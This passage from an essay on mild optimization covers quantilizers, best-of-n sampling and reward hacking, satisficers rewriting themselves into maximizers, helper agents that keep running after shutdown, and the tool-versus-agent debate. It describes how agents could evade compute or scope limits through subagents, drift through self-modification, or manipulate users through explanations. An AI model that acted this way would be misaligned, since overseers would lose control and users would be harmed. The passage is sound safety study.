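Even where the guarantee applies, a quantilizer can fail. If every high-scoring action does serious hidden harm, no value of q helps, because the score itself is bad. If q is too large, the agent mostly picks mediocre actions, and if it is too small, only harmful actions remain. In the earlier example, where the 100 cheapest of a million rosters were dangerous, any q of 0.0001 or less guarantees a dangerous roster. An alternative design picks at random among actions that score within some percentage of the best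 one. It is less likely to include mediocre actions but more likely to include only harmful ones.

It helps to arrange the task so that safe plans score well. For example, if an agent has to make one paperclip, its score is capped, and it has wire and simple tools within reach, then it has many harmless options, most of which score about as well as possible. A hospital could similarly negotiate an agency contract in advance, so that a supervisor that needs six nurses has an ordinary way to get them.

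Demski and Garrabrant raise the more difficult question of where a trusted distribution comes from. Human behavior is the obvious source, but records of it contain little information about rare events. A hospital would need records of several million decisions to establish that its planners cause a disaster once in a million. In practice, a developer would train a model to imitate the planners, and the model might take the disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions. A 0.01-quantilizer built on that model could take it 1% of the time, 100 times the limit for one built on the planners' real behavior.

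The safety of human actions also depends on who takes them and how often. A manager who signs one unusual contract a year does little damage if it turns out badly, but a supervisor that signs contracts for 500 hospitals on the same morning, all drawn from the same distribution of ordinary contracts, could do much more. If people almost never do something, a quantilizer almost never does it either, whether it is a disaster or a brilliant idea. Taylor also describes a "targeted-impact" version, which only needs to have a low impact within a restricted domain. This places weaker requirements on the base distribution, but someone has to choose the domain.

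### A maximizer with a few bits of output

One objection is that a quantilizer is no better than a maximizer whose answers have to be very short. On this view, a q-quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

1. *The quantilizer does at least as well.* There are roughly 2ⁿ possible answers of up to n bits. If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best of these answers holds a share of the probability not far below 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer with a q of about that size picks this answer or others that score as well or better.
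2. *The maximizer does at least as well.* A fixed random-number generator can produce a numbered list of strategies, drawn fairly from the base distribution. Somewhere in the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries there is almost certainly one from the top 1/2ⁿ. Its position on the list takes only slightly more than n bits to write down, so the maximizer can name it.

Many safety researchers already doubt that restricting an AI's outputs is enough to make it safe, so according to the objection, quantilizing isn't enough either.

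The argument does show that a few bits can have a large effect. Seven bits are enough to choose one of 128 programs to run, and one of those programs could be a powerful optimizer. A quantilizer poses the same danger if running such a program is common enough in its base distribution.

But the argument compares only scores, and Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden costs. The argument's first half also relies on a base distribution that favors short descriptions. "Build a maximizer" is a short description, but hospital planners hardly ever build one. A 0.01-quantilizer with the planners' behavior as its base would build one at most 100 times as often as they do. A maximizer that can express the idea in seven bits would build one every time if that plan scores best.

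The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the cap on hidden cost, so ten would raise it about a thousandfold, which matters a lot when the whole allowance is 6.6 bits.

The protection returns if the maximizer has to choose from a small set of samples freshly drawn from the trusted distribution. Developers of language models already do this routinely and call it best-of-n sampling.

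### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n draws, so it can return a particular answer only if that answer is drawn. The chance of drawing it is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore multiplies expected hidden cost by at most n, just as a quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q.

Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer both have a cap of 100, but the quantilizer selects harder. By the standard formula, also cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), best-of-100 diverges from the base distribution by at most 3.6 nats (5.2 bits). The quantilizer diverges by log(100), or 4.6 nats (6.6 bits). The quantilizer always lands in the top 1%, while the best of 100 draws does so only 63% of the time. Yet each has about a 1% chance of landing in the top 0.01%, where the most misleading scores may be. For the same worst-case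 cap, the quantilizer gets a higher average score.

Best-of-n is popular because it takes little compute, whereas a developer approximating a 0.01-quantilizer might have to draw 10,000 answers and choose one at random from the top 100. Both methods use the language model itself as the base distribution. This makes samples easy to get but not necessarily trustworthy, because a model trained on human writing only approximates human behavior, and further training moves it further away.

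The damage from a flawed score grows with n. If the score's root-mean-square error under the base distribution is ε, a cap of n limits the average error on the chosen answer to ε√n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the damage can grow this fast by constructing problems in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to ε√n.

A common comparison is with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the true value of the chosen answers either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a fall followed by a rise. The theorem is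 useful in practice because it means there is at most one peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak if there is one, but it needs a sample of true values to calibrate against, which may not be available for a supervisor's most important decisions.

### Softer and more pessimistic selection

Several methods weaken best-of-n without abandoning it. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is its score. With λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, makes the number of draws random, at one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. The density of its choices at score percentile x is

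(μx + 1)e^(μ(x − 1))

The density is highest at the top, x = 1, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. This maximum is the same kind of cap that a quantilizer has.

Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. This setup favors soft selection because all the errors are at the top. They then used small reward models trained on noisy preference labels, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In the cases where true reward would have declined, tuning λ or n prevented it. When a proxy consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best policy was not to select at all.

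How much softer selection helps depends on the scorer. Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to expose safety problems, using another language model to judge true quality. With the weak scorer, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n is the better choice if the scorer makes no errors.

The newest evidence comes from robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot's control model propose up to 75 short movements at a time and a simulator score each one for safety and progress. They deliberately introduced errors into the simulator by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm too weak or too responsive. They tested every setting on 60 task cases, with ten attempts at each.

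Choosing the best of 75 movements raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over the three kinds of error. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%. So a flawed scorer was better than none on average, though some tasks went badly wrong. In a banana-placing task, the share of attempts with a safety violation rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with fifty.

Soft selection among 75 candidates increased safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive. With noisy positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These improvements are modest, given that each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. No single level of softness was best in every case.

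Khattar and colleagues also tried reweighting the safety and progress scores, following a calibration method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). The reweighting worked well on one group of tasks, but across all the held-out cases it barely changed safe completion for the over-responsive arm and made results worse for the weak arm.

None of this removes errors that the scorer can't detect. With noisy positions, Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that never chose a movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The robot still made 95 unsafe decisions with five candidates and 161 with 75. That rise is far smaller than the fifteenfold increase in the worst-case cap, which suggests the cap is very pessimistic for ordinary errors. But the robot chooses a new movement every five steps, up to 40 times per attempt. If errors combined across choices, the worst-case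 cap for a whole attempt would be 75⁴⁰, which is too large to offer any protection.

Pessimistic selection instead lowers the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted its prediction error from the score. They trained it only on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test, then tried it on harder math problems and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. A language model with three billion parameters produced up to 512 answers to each question. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

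| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. This resembles Carey's result that imitation can have the best guarantee when the score is bad enough. Part of the benefit may just be better formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because it lacked the required final line.

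Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bring practice closer to Taylor's original rule. They penalize a selection rule for making answers more than M times as likely as they are in the base distribution, so a quantilizer with 1/q = M would incur no penalty. They prove that with a suitable M, performance doesn't decay however many answers the system draws, so extra computing no longer means optimizing the score harder.

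However, Sriraman and Block measure performance by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a random one from the base model. They prove that ordinary best-of-n is also optimal by this measure if n is well tuned. Win rate doesn't measure how much worse a losing answer is, so one disastrous decision in 10,000 would hardly affect a supervisor's win rate. The quantilizer's guarantee is meant to limit that kind of loss.

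Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, and that the added safety would not justify the loss. The experiments on softer selection don't settle this, since they involve short answers and movements instead of long plans. If the options' scores follow a bell curve, a 0.01-quantilizer averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million options is at about 4.9. That loss could be ruinous for an AI that designs chips but tolerable for a supervisor that only decides which chip to order.

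## Whether a mild agent stays mild when it builds or calls strong optimizers

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, and turning itself into a maximizer may be such a plan. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the standard argument, which has four steps:

1. *A maximizer reaches any threshold at least as surely.* Compare two agents with the same goal, knowledge and abilities. Wherever their choices differ in expected score, the satisficer's choice has the lower one. The exception is a world in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer.
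2. *Becoming a maximizer is therefore good enough whenever some other plan is.* If the satisficer knows a strategy that reaches its threshold, a maximizer could carry out that strategy or a better one.
3. *Becoming a maximizer may be the easiest plan.* This is likely if the strategy is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code.
4. *Nothing in the satisficer's rule forbids it.* The rule only checks whether the expected score reaches the threshold.

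Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed an exceptionally careful ban on such plans.

The title overstates the argument, which shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it prefers to. One commenter asked why an agent that already expects to reach its threshold would change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to stay the same either, because a satisficer looks for an action that is good enough now and doesn't try to remain satisfied later. If the agent is required to stay above the threshold forever, it can comply by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it gets there, since without new information its expected score never changes.

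The third step depends on the technology. A supervisor built on a neural network can't become a maximizer by editing a line of code. It would probably have to train a new network, and it couldn't be certain what the training would produce. Writing or calling a separate optimizer is much easier, so the argument is more worrying when it concerns helpers.

### The game-show case

A commenter named BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she can't refuse the 9, because 9 is enough. Her expected prize before the toss is

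- as a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the maximizer reaches the agent's target, so the agent rewrites itself as one. Picking at random between the 9 and the 10 would not change this, because it raises the average only to 8.75.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing but may also approve of others. Sally's case is worse because she can't approve of her own way of choosing.

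Sally doesn't need to become a maximizer in general, though. Raising her threshold to 10 after a win would work just as well. So would choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it, as an "updateless" agent does. An updateless satisficer behaves like a maximizer in this game only because Sally's target is the highest achievable average, though Armstrong took the result to mean that updateless satisficers already behave like maximizers. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would meet it and she could choose between them in her usual way. A supervisor with an easily reachable target would rarely face Sally's problem.

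Other commenters proposed changing what Sally counts as success. If she caps her utility at 9 paperclips, both strategies are worth 8.5 and she is indifferent between them. If she accepts only averages between 8.25 and 8.75, becoming a maximizer fails and she prefers to stay as she is.

### Agents with a ceiling

Armstrong later developed the idea of a ceiling himself. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which keeps the expected value of U between a floor and a ceiling. His companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), explains that a satisficer with only a floor can accept any choice a maximizer would make, because a higher expected score is always acceptable. A ceiling rules out some of those choices.

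Suppose an agent sees two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its score is whichever it picks. Picking blindly averages 1/2, and always picking the larger number averages 2/3. If the agent has to average almost exactly 1/2, picking blindly is fine. If it has to average 2/3, it has to maximize. In between, it might pick the larger number when both are above 1/2 and pick blindly otherwise, which averages

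¼ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/2 + ¼ × 1/4 = 25/48

(Armstrong's post gives 19/48 because of a slip in the first term.) No natural utility function would make a maximizer behave this way.

Aiming for a middle range can also require an agent to choose inconsistently or at random. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, one of them, picked at random, is unavailable, and the agent has to average between 4 and 6. If it ranks the actions in any consistent order and always takes the higher-ranked one available, its average is at most 3.3 or at least 6.7. It can average 5 by choosing in a circle, taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, or by choosing at random.

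So a ceiling removes the direct route to becoming a maximizer, but it doesn't make an agent stable. In the comments, Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn into something else very quickly. He also concedes that such an agent can mix an extreme plan with deliberate waste. For example, a hospital supervisor that must save between $9,000 and $11,000 on average could take a 10% chance of carrying out a ruthless plan that saves $100,000, and otherwise do nothing. One commenter suggests limiting the variance as well, which would exclude this gamble because its standard deviation is $30,000. The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues also control an average, so they need separate safety criteria to exclude ruthless plans.

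### Small tolerances that add up

A maximizer has a reason to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would do worse at achieving the current one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

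That reassurance covers only perfect maximizers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that tolerates a loss of up to ε in each decision. It can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, and it discounts the future, so that a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much. After t steps, the worst-case loss of future value is roughly

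min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss grows because the agent discounts future value. A self-modification that will reduce value by ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t counts as a loss of only ε today, so the agent may accept it. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose at most 10. Its worst-case loss starts at 0.01, passes 1 at about step 45, and reaches 10 by step 67. A perfect maximizer whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most about 0.2, however long it runs.

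This danger differs from Armstrong's because a tolerant agent can drift towards any goal. The result assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no one can correct it, and it describes only the worst case. The result is a good reason to keep a mild supervisor from changing its own code or training.

### Helpers that keep working

An agent that can't rewrite itself may still build another agent. Tim Tyler's essay *Stopping Superintelligence* (2009) considers a machine that switches itself off on schedule and leaves behind "an army of its minions and hired help" still doing its original task. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, who also wrote a 2009 essay on the topic, calls this the real problem with satisficers. Building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple way for a satisficer to get enough, and the helper may carry on after the satisficer has finished.

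For example, a hospital supervisor that needs six extra nurses for the weekend could write a program that recruits as many nurses as possible. Once the ward has its six nurses, the supervisor has met its goal and stops, but the program keeps signing contracts because its goal has no upper limit.

Tyler thinks careful engineering can handle most of this. The agent should treat helpers it builds as parts of itself and switch them off along with itself. It should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. Before it shuts down, it should enter a quiet period in which its utility depends on not doing its earlier work, so that it has a reason to stop its helpers and contractors. People should also switch it off regularly and inspect it, though Tyler expects them to be reluctant because it will be so useful.

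He also identifies a dilemma that these measures don't remove. An agent that cares about what happens after its shutdown date has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage things. If it doesn't care, it can postpone problems until after that date, like a factory whose waste starts leaking after the owners have left.

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) is much less optimistic. If a rule limits an agent's computer cycles, the agent can use the cycles it has to build a helper without that limit. It can get around limits on energy in the same way, and a satisficer can satisfice by creating a maximizer. Even an agent with a reason to shut itself down may have no reason to shut down its helpers.

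### What the two-layer arrangement relies on

In the two-layer arrangement, people supply the helpers in advance. Each helper solves a fixed kind of problem, and each call ends when the helper returns an answer. The supervisor never has to decide whether to build a maximizer, because building one is not among its options.

Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) lists several ways to control helpers. One is to give the agent a fixed set of outputs, which can prevent it from creating any helpers. The others are to make helpers impossible to create without breaking a rule against disruptive or detectable actions, to limit their influence, and to ensure that they keep the original agent's values. A fixed set of outputs has the advantage that designers can check it without knowing how the supervisor thinks.

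But the protection depends on what the supervisor's ordinary tools can do. If one of them runs any code it receives, the supervisor can write the recruiting program itself. If the supervisor can send email and spend money, it can pay a contractor to write the program. A solver that can start background jobs may leave something running after it returns its answer. The supervisor also must not be able to change the solver's time limit or widen the problem it works on. So either the tool list has to exclude general-purpose tools, or people have to approve each use of them. A supervisor that meets an unfamiliar problem then has to wait for someone to provide a new tool.

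Some of these limits appear in current rules for AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agreed scope for autonomous work. The scope can list the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest finishing time, and it must include a shutdown timer. A model may not create sub-agents, acquire resources or modify itself without explicit authorization. If it delegates work, it must ensure that its sub-agents and their own sub-agents keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop.

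These rules address the helper that never stops, but they don't make it mild. A sub-agent with the same budget, tools and deadline as its supervisor could still search for the cheapest possible roster. The rules also work only if the model follows them or the surrounding software enforces them. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form partly so that the platform can enforce it, which is more dependable than relying only on the model's training.

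### Why a quantilizer's successors may not quantilize

AI safety researchers say that a design "tiles" if agents with that design build successors that share it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. They note that existing formal results on agents trusting their successors cover satisficers. But that trust concerns whether the successor will achieve the goal, which a maximizer could also do.

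Random choice looks wasteful to an agent that judges it by the score. A random pick from the cheapest tenth of rosters can't save more on average than the cheapest roster. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* states more generally that randomizing can maximize an ordinary utility function only if every option that might be picked is optimal. An agent that modified itself to raise its expected score would therefore remove its randomness.

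Arbital points out in the quantilizer's favor that it is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Its cap on the probability of rare actions also applies to that rewrite. But the rewrite is permanent and removes the cap from every later action. Even with a cap of one in 10,000 per decision, the chance that the quantilizer rewrites itself at least once over 10,000 independent decisions can reach 63%.

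Building a maximizer may not be rare in the base distribution, either. Software engineers who need a scheduling program often write one that minimizes cost. If such programs make up a tenth of the programs in the base distribution and score best, a 0.1-quantilizer may write one every time. Retraining can also make a rare action common. If developers update the base distribution using the supervisor's own past decisions, each round can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q. With q = 0.1, an action that people take once in 1,000 decisions could become the supervisor's only choice after three rounds. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original human distribution fixed.

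*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* offers a way to make quantilizing stable. Its agent assumes that its utility function will always contain errors, which are small on average under the base distribution but may occur wherever they do the most harm. Quantilizing is the best response to such errors, as in the earlier derivation from Goodhart's law, so the agent has no reason to consider its randomness wasteful.

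The post proves that such an agent never expects to do better by replacing this attitude with a different objective, provided it updates in a particular way as it learns. This update requires the agent to know how it would have behaved in situations that never arose, because possible errors that it would have guarded against well in those situations need less attention now. This is hard to calculate for a hospital, where the situations that didn't arise are practically endless. The theorem also doesn't rule out a change to an objective that the agent expects to be equally good.

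### When calling the solver is one of the options

A quantilizer can use a strong optimizer without building one if "run the solver and carry out its answer" is already one of its possible actions. The guarantee limits the probability of this action, s, to D(s)/q, where D(s) is how often people take it. If people take it often, the guarantee may allow the quantilizer to take it every time.

Take the earlier example in which the 100 cheapest of a million rosters, and no others, are dangerous. Suppose planners draw up the roster by hand nine months in ten, with a one-in-10,000 risk. In the other months they use an old solver that returns the cheapest of ten random candidates, which is dangerous about one time in 1,000. Their overall risk is

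0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

A 0.1-quantilizer choosing between the two methods calls the solver every month, because the solver's rosters are cheaper on average and 0.1/0.1 = 1. The risk is then 0.001 a month, below the guaranteed limit of 0.0019.

Now the hospital installs a new solver that searches all million rosters. The supervisor's instructions, the tool's name and the planners' records stay the same, so the supervisor still calls the solver every month, and every roster it carries out is dangerous. The guarantee still holds mathematically, because planners who used the new solver one month in ten would face a risk of about 10%, and the guarantee only limits the supervisor's risk to ten times that, or about 100%. But anyone relying on the old records would still expect a monthly risk of at most 0.19%.

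The guarantee therefore covers a tool call only to the extent that the base distribution already contains calls to tools that strong. A record of people using a weaker tool provides little evidence about the new one, even if the two have the same interface. The guarantee also depends on how people use the tool. If planners always show the solver's roster to a head nurse before adopting it, their record supports running the solver, asking the head nurse, and carrying out what remains after her review. It provides much less support for carrying out the solver's answer unchecked.

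Using a smaller base distribution doesn't solve this. If developers remove all calls to strong tools, the supervisor can't use the solvers, which are the purpose of the arrangement. Developers could instead treat the final roster as the action, so that the cap applies to each roster however the supervisor found it. That restores the original guarantee, but the supervisor must then estimate how likely people would be to choose each roster and reject solver answers that people would almost never choose.

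### Mildness for everything the agent sets in motion

Mildness should extend to everything the agent sets in motion. In Arbital's version of this requirement, building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as a mild solution, however little effort it takes, but building an equally mild one might. Any optimizer the agent creates by accident should also count against it.

Turning this into a formal rule would require defining "helper". Armstrong asks whether a corporation is one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. His best candidate in the 2015 post is something that reacts intelligently and makes plans, but an agent could then build helpers that don't react in the way the definition specifies. Very simple devices raise the same question, since Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world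 to have a particular temperature.

It would also require a way to measure how hard a helper optimizes. In Armstrong's 2016 example, an agent called Clippy wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals all the others. Clippy has to go to sleep before anyone announces the right door, so it programs a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time, a difference of about 6.6 bits.

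Then Armstrong adds a guard who is trying to stop the robot. The robot could kill the guard with a neutron bomb without looking, aim a cannon at the guard, or talk its way past. All three get it to the doors, but the bomb takes the least information processing and talking takes the most. A rule that limited the helper's processing would therefore favor the bomb. A rule that counted only whether the robot got the paperclip would treat all three alike. Armstrong hoped to build a definition of helpers from examples like this, but thought the attempt would probably fail without another idea.

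Limiting the agent's total influence on the world avoids having to define a helper, since whatever a helper does counts as the agent's influence too. But this approach depends on how influence is defined. For example, if the rule is that the agent must leave little influence behind if it ever stops, the agent has a reason to build the kind of powerful helpers the rule was meant to prevent, so that they would carefully undo its work if it stopped.

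A strict version of the requirement would also be too restrictive for the two-layer arrangement. A roster solver that finds the cheapest of a million options applies 20 bits of optimization, and the supervisor is what runs it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar tension in an agent that builds houses. The agent needs a part that works on stairs only as parts of a house, but giving that part the whole goal would in effect put a second house-builder inside the first. The two-layer arrangement allows a solver that works only on wages, provided it returns a roster and does nothing else.

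## The dispute over tools and agents

A solver that returns a roster and does nothing else is a tool, in the sense that Holden Karnofsky gave the word in May 2012. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which defines both kinds of software by two steps:

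1. *Calculate.* Using existing data D, the software works out which action A would maximize a parameter P. Tools and agents both do this.
2. *Display or execute.* A tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. An agent carries out A.

The definition puts no limit on how hard the software searches in the first step. A solver that applies 20 bits of pressure is a tool if a head nurse reads its roster and decides what to do with it, and an agent if it sends the roster straight to the staff. In the two-layer arrangement, the narrow optimizers are tools, but the supervisor that uses them is an agent, so a person may not see what the tools display.

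### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's model for a tool is Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no reason to trick the driver, because it has no overall goal that depends on what the driver does next.

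This distinguishes a tool from an "oracle", which safety researchers usually pictured as an AI with its own goals that people confine to answering questions. Such an oracle might manipulate people to escape. Karnofsky thinks it is a category error to say that a tool wants anything.

Karnofsky argued that people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since practically all software could work that way. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores instead of choosing one. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting. If so, programmers could leave out the acting. People could examine a powerful tool's plans before trying them, and could even use a tool to help design a safe agent.

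He answered three objections. If AI advances by improving its own code, a tool could run a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, and the result would be a new tool. If a tool needs more data to score its options, it can explain what it would collect and why, and people can drop review steps that experience shows are unnecessary. If someone builds an agent to gain power over rivals, that person is ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy is security measures.

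The second answer is a larger concession than it seems, because dropping review steps one at a time, each for a good reason, gradually turns a tool into an agent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, calculates how useful each outcome is, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, points to four components of this program that nobody had explained how to build:

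- one that works out what the user wants
- one that predicts the consequences of actions
- one that finds a good plan without checking every possible plan
- one that explains the plan to the user

Even software that gives driving directions can't check every route, because there are too many. Standard search methods can still guarantee a route whose length or travel time is within a known factor of the best. General planning offers no such guarantee. The plan would depend on both the goal and which plans the software can easily generate, so people who knew the goal would not know what kind of plan to expect.

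Yudkowsky uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the problem and writing new code that searched in a different and better way, not by relying on the brain's built-in ability to plan. A planner that beats humanity's best answers would therefore have to do original research and write its own programs. So the harmless-sounding first step, "calculate which action A would maximize P", could be a large research project. Karnofsky's definition allows that, as long as the research stays inside the computer, but a system that invents and runs new programs is much harder to vouch for than one that follows a fixed search procedure.

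People may be unable to understand or check a plan even when the software explains it. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people might be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. One fix is to require plans that people can understand, but software that does this well has to model its user, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and optimize its explanation on that basis.

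A commenter called Viliam_Bur gave an example of where this could lead. A patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will soon die and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate.

Other targets could fail in other ways. Software that chooses explanations by how good their results are might tell people something false to get them to act in the way it rates best. Software that aims to make the user happy might persuade the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky argues that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that someone still has to turn into a safe program. He doesn't say that any particular failure is certain, and he allows that a planning tool might be the best design.

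An earlier discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”...*, answers the cheapest-cure example by saying that a tool should choose its answer separately from how to present it, so that it does not choose a presentation for its effects. Google Maps, for example, draws a route the same way regardless of how the driver will react. Similarly, a roster solver could always show the shifts, the wage bill and any broken work rules.

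This works when people know in advance which facts matter. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky describes a case where they don't. A planner asked to free up a lot of computer storage might propose overwriting everyone's music collection. Any plan has too many effects to list, and choosing which ones to mention requires understanding what people value. A fixed display can't manipulate anyone, but it may leave out an important effect that an adaptive display, which has to model the reader, might include.

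Karnofsky and Yudkowsky then argued about how much ordinary engineering could do about this. Karnofsky noted that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps's calculations either, yet its developers had built an interface that made its predictions useful, and they could improve it by trial and error. Yudkowsky answered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, so anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of inspecting it. Their disagreement is about how far experience with ordinary software carries over to much more capable systems, and neither had evidence that could settle it.

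Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he disputed that most software works by making suggestions. People mostly notice the software that needs their approval, but computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

### Gwern's two arguments

The essayist Gwern Branwen generalizes this observation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools both commercially and intellectually.

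The commercial argument is that human approval becomes a bottleneck. If review takes a share h of the total time, and the rest of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

By Amdahl's law, the speedup can never exceed 1/h, where h is the fraction of the original time spent on review. If review takes half the time, even an infinitely fast solver only doubles the speed. As the AI improves, review takes up more of the remaining time, and a company gains more by removing it.

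Reviewers also add less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Users also ultimately want results rather than advice, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it.

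The pressure to remove human review depends on how often decisions have to be made. Spending an hour checking a monthly roster adds little to a hospital's workload. But if the supervisor moves nurses between wards fifty times a shift, approving every move could occupy a manager full-time. In the two-layer arrangement, the pressure would therefore be strongest for the supervisor, which has the broadest reach. Gwern accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure never to go away.

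The intellectual argument is that software reaches better conclusions if it can choose what to compute and what to observe. Neural networks do better when they can focus on the relevant parts of an input, spend longer on hard cases, or select the examples they learn from. Similarly, a medical trial that analyzes results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the planned number of patients, and one that assigns more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate can improve on a trial with equal groups by 50% or more.

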